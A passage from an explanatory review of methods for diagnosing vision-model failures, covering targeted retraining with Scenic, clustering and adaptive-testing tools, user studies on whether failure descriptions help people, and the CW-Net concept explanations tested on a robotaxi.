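Retraining on the general Scenic program, with the same number of images as before, did not fix this failure. The targeted program then raised the share of starting points around the intersection, between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The share along the rest of the runway fell from 60% to 15%.

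| Training images | Runs that met the target | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| General program, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| General program, evenly spread sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| More starts near the intersection and the beginning | 86% | 0.5% |

The largest gain, from 55% to 82%, came from the general program, which didn't target any particular weakness. The new network performed consistently throughout the day, although nobody had added extra images of early mornings or shadows. The gain is poor evidence for any single rule, since greater variety in the training images could explain it.

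The targeted program provides better evidence, because the researchers could see where performance changed. Performance improved near the intersection, though the plane still typically strayed several metres there. It got worse on the rest of the runway, probably because the network had seen fewer images of it. A real weakness at the intersection would produce this pattern, but a general benefit from new images would not. The overall increase from 83% to 86% is much weaker evidence.

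A search algorithm provided independent support. It began with the general program and gradually shifted the distribution towards failures of the retrained network. After about 1,200 runs, 95% of its starting points lay between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, although it had no information about the intersection.

But retraining can also fail to improve the network when the weakness is real. In a further experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network with 82% success and continued its training with 20% more images. When the extra images came from the general program, success rose to 85%. When they all showed the area around the intersection, success fell to 73%. The added images probably upset the balance of the training set, but a developer who used retraining as the only test might have concluded that the intersection was not a problem.

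An improvement that a rule predicted is evidence for the rule but not proof, because other changes could have the same effect. The new images may help just because there are more of them, or because they share some other property. Training settings can also affect the result, as the higher learning rate may have in GH-ESD's test with bicycles. Two networks trained on the same data can differ by a few points if they start from different random weights.

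A fair test needs a comparison network trained with the same settings on the same number of randomly chosen new images. The developer should train both networks several times and measure their performance on new cases that match the rule and new cases that don't. If the rule names a real weakness, the targeted images should improve performance more than the random ones, mainly on the matching cases.

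Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, came close to this design. They generated 5,453 images covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather, and used them to test detectors that find vehicles in aerial photographs. The detectors repeatedly did worst on urban and industrial scenes, as they did with real photographs. The researchers then added about 2,000 real images of a weak scene type to training sets of 28,000 to 147,000 images. This raised average precision by up to 13% and took far fewer images than adding photographs without targeting a weak scene type.

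But all the added urban images came from Miami, and all the industrial ones from Los Angeles. The detectors may have learned something about urban scenes in general, or about the buildings, light and cameras of one city. Testing the retrained detectors on urban photographs from several other cities would help show which.

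## Do semantic features help people diagnose errors?

A rule that passes every check may still not help the person who reads it. In the studies so far, descriptions of failures helped people find more failures and, in some tasks, better judge when to trust a model. There is less evidence that descriptions help people state the cause of a failure, and hardly any that they help people choose a repair. Most studies also showed participants the images, so they tested descriptions as an addition to the raw data rather than a substitute for it.

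### Predicting, explaining and repairing

A detector might miss oncoming cars at dusk because their headlights are on. A developer who knows only that it fails at dusk can predict many of its errors, but must know about the headlights to state the cause. Choosing a repair requires knowing which new images would help. Photographs of cars with their headlights on at night might help, but more photographs of cars with their headlights off at dusk would not.

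Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that people can predict a model's decisions without knowing what the model uses. They showed 200 participants plots of a signal over time, with a region highlighted to indicate which part a simulated AI had used to sort the signal into one of two classes. After 20 rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 more signals. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. The participants saw raw signals with highlighted regions, which are closer to heatmaps than to named features, but the result is a good reason to test separately whether people can predict a model's decisions and whether they can explain them.

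Because studies with people are slow, some researchers instead have a language model read the explanations and predict the outputs of the model under test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models can bypass concept-based explanations in such tests. If a language model can predict the output from the input alone, a high score doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

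### Naming a weakness from grouped images

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether grouping a model's errors helps people name its weaknesses. The 15 participants were computer science students who had worked in machine learning or a related field, or had taken a graduate-level course in one. Each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down, for each group, where the model seemed to do badly. The groups came from Domino, a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of errors. Participants saw the images without tags or captions, so the study tested the grouping rather than ready-made descriptions.

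For each description, the researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a separate sample of matching images. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
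|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Compared with random errors, both methods produced groups with significantly more matching images, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. For the two grouping methods, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60% versus 61%).

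This happens because the methods search for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all broccoli, including the broccoli in 30 of 100 photographs of pizza. A method could return 20 of those 30 photographs as a group. People would describe the group as "broccoli on pizza", but the model misses broccoli just as often when there is no pizza.

Participants also interpreted the same images differently. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. Developers who look at the same errors could therefore collect different training images.

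Concept-based explanations do not necessarily solve this problem. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants to identify the attributes that an image classifier relied on. Participants who only compared images with the classifier's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. This is the most direct evidence on whether explanations help people state the cause of a model's behaviour. The result may not apply to features that people have checked, such as the weather in a simulator.

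### Searching for failures in words

A developer can avoid some wrong descriptions of a model's errors by testing each suspicion immediately. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool for doing this. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching photographs among five billion from the internet. The user marks some outputs of the model being tested as right or wrong, and CLIP then searches for photographs that resemble both the description and the failures. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

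The study's 40 participants had all taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched by description only. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and 12 of them found at least two separate weaknesses with it, compared with one using the simpler version. Some discovered, for example, that Google's commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. Participants looked at images throughout, since marking them was part of the task. Both versions accepted descriptions in words, so the comparison shows the benefit of the adaptive search, not of language itself.

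AdaVision's descriptions also applied to new images. For six types of object, a strong classifier failed on 28% of new photographs that matched these descriptions, but on only 7% to 9% of those that matched captions generated automatically from Domino's groups, even after the researchers excluded nonsensical captions. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had correctly named many of Domino's groups by looking at them, so the automatic captions may explain much of the difference, though the two studies used different models.

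To test a repair, the AdaVision researchers retrained the classifier on 600 photographs that matched 30 of the descriptions. Accuracy on new matching photographs rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. Retraining instead on 600 ordinary photographs of the same objects raised accuracy on the matching photographs to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on the descriptions. The researchers planned the repair themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have chosen a good one.

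*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that choice. Six experts from the driver-assistance and automated-driving industry spent half an hour with a tool that groups a detector's errors and writes an explanation for each group. They could also see the images. Three of them examined a person detector and saved eight groups of errors, such as people inside vehicles. Retraining the detector on similar images raised its mean average precision from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, while retraining on the original data lowered it to 0.727. However, the study did not include experts choosing groups without the tool, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same images in which the experts had found the errors.

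The tool can also make a suspicion look better supported than it is. One expert searched for cars in snowy weather, and the tool reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. At those rates, the group's 5 false detections and 8 missed cars imply only 3 correct detections. The tool searches the errors first and then adds correct detections that resemble them, so snow could seem to be a weakness even if the detector finds most cars in snow, as pizza did in the broccoli example.

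### Telling people when to distrust a model

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people rules about when to rely on a traffic-light detector. Each rule described a kind of scene, such as an uncongested highway at night, and recommended either using or ignoring the detector's answer. Participants practised on an example of each kind of scene, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and then read the rule. Afterwards they judged whether 20 blurred street photographs contained a traffic light. Each group had 50 people.

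| How participants worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the detector | 78.5% |
| With the detector, no lessons | 77.2% |
| With the detector, after lessons with rules | 82.6% |
| With the detector, after practice on Domino's groups without descriptions | 80.4% |
| With the detector and recommendations during the task, no lessons | 81.4% |

Only people whose lessons included rules did significantly better than people who had no lessons. But they did just 2.2 percentage points better than people who practiced without descriptions, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the gain may come more from practice and feedback than from the rules. In a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, the lessons had no effect.

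Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people accurate warnings about an invented AI's weaknesses. The 225 participants classified birds, satellite images or hotel reviews, and could see or read each item themselves. In the bird task, the AI often confused two species of woodpecker. People who saw only its answers tended to follow its mistakes, while people who also read a warning did better. In the hotel review task, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the reviews they covered, probably because participants couldn't tell which reviews were fake even when they knew the AI was unreliable.

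### CW-Net on a real car

The most realistic test of named concepts took place on a Motional robotaxi. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and *Nature* published a later version of the study in September 2026. CW-Net explains a planner, which decides where the car should go, rather than a perception model.

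It resembles a concept bottleneck model, but wraps around a planner that already exists:

1. The first part of the planner turns information about the surroundings into activations.
2. CW-Net translates these activations into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses the concepts to choose the car's path.
4. A display shows the concepts to the driver in real time.

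*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News) reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, one of the researchers, reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in a comparison with leading driving algorithms. The team tested the car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas with an experienced safety driver. They used an experimental planner with known gaps, which gave CW-Net something to explain.

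In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Removing the cone alone disproved the driver's belief, but the display gave a better explanation.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. This is stronger evidence for the value of the concepts, because the car's behaviour gave no sign of the fault.

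This case also shows a limit of the explanations. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a named concept must have triggered it, but here the braking came from outside the planner. The useful clue was the cyclist's absence from the explanation.

Kenny and colleagues also ran a study with 120 people, based on events from the road tests. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. The drop is large, but it measures whether people gave up a wrong belief, not whether they could predict what the car would do next. MIT News reports that later online studies, using real situations from Las Vegas, found a significant improvement in prediction, but it doesn't give the effect size.

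The supplement to the 2024 version shows that CW-Net's concepts had weak precision. It also describes a fourth case, which the researchers dropped, where people followed an explanation that later turned out to be wrong. CW-Net's design ensures that the planner uses the value labelled "close to cyclist", but it doesn't ensure that this value is high only when a cyclist is near.

The most useful lesson for perception models is that correct behaviour can hide a fault. Tomov notes that the car as a whole detected the cyclist, so collecting more photographs of cyclists would not have fixed the planner. Similarly, a detector may find every bus in a test set because it recognises bus stops. The driver's experience is less applicable, because a driver notices an unexpected stop and knows it needs explaining, while a missed pedestrian may go unnoticed until someone compares the model's output with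 the ground truth.

### When a wrong description sounds right

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read an AI's reasoning, which sometimes contained a deliberate flaw. Those who noticed the flaw reported much less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their actual performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

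Additional details can make the problem worse. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) used a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone. Adding irrelevant information to the model's explanations increased participants' trust in it, and the few who had concerns couldn't accurately say what was wrong. Irrelevant conditions in a long rule, such as the time and weather in Kim and colleagues' second scenario, might have a similar effect by making the rule seem more precise.

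Knowledge of the subject and access to the images both make wrong descriptions easier to notice. Baer and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. According to one explanation in Yan and colleagues' study, a detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The problem was more likely that its boxes covered only part of each dog. The explanation was among those that the experts disagreed about or rated poorly, but an expert who had only the text would have had little reason to doubt it.

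Showing evidence against a conclusion can also help people catch errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the percentage of wrong answers among those people judged correct. False trust was very high when people read only arguments for the AI's answer, and lowest when they read arguments both for and against it.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools for finding weaknesses should likewise look for images that contradict the user's description. In the broccoli example, the developer would then see the 70 pizza photos in which the model had found broccoli.
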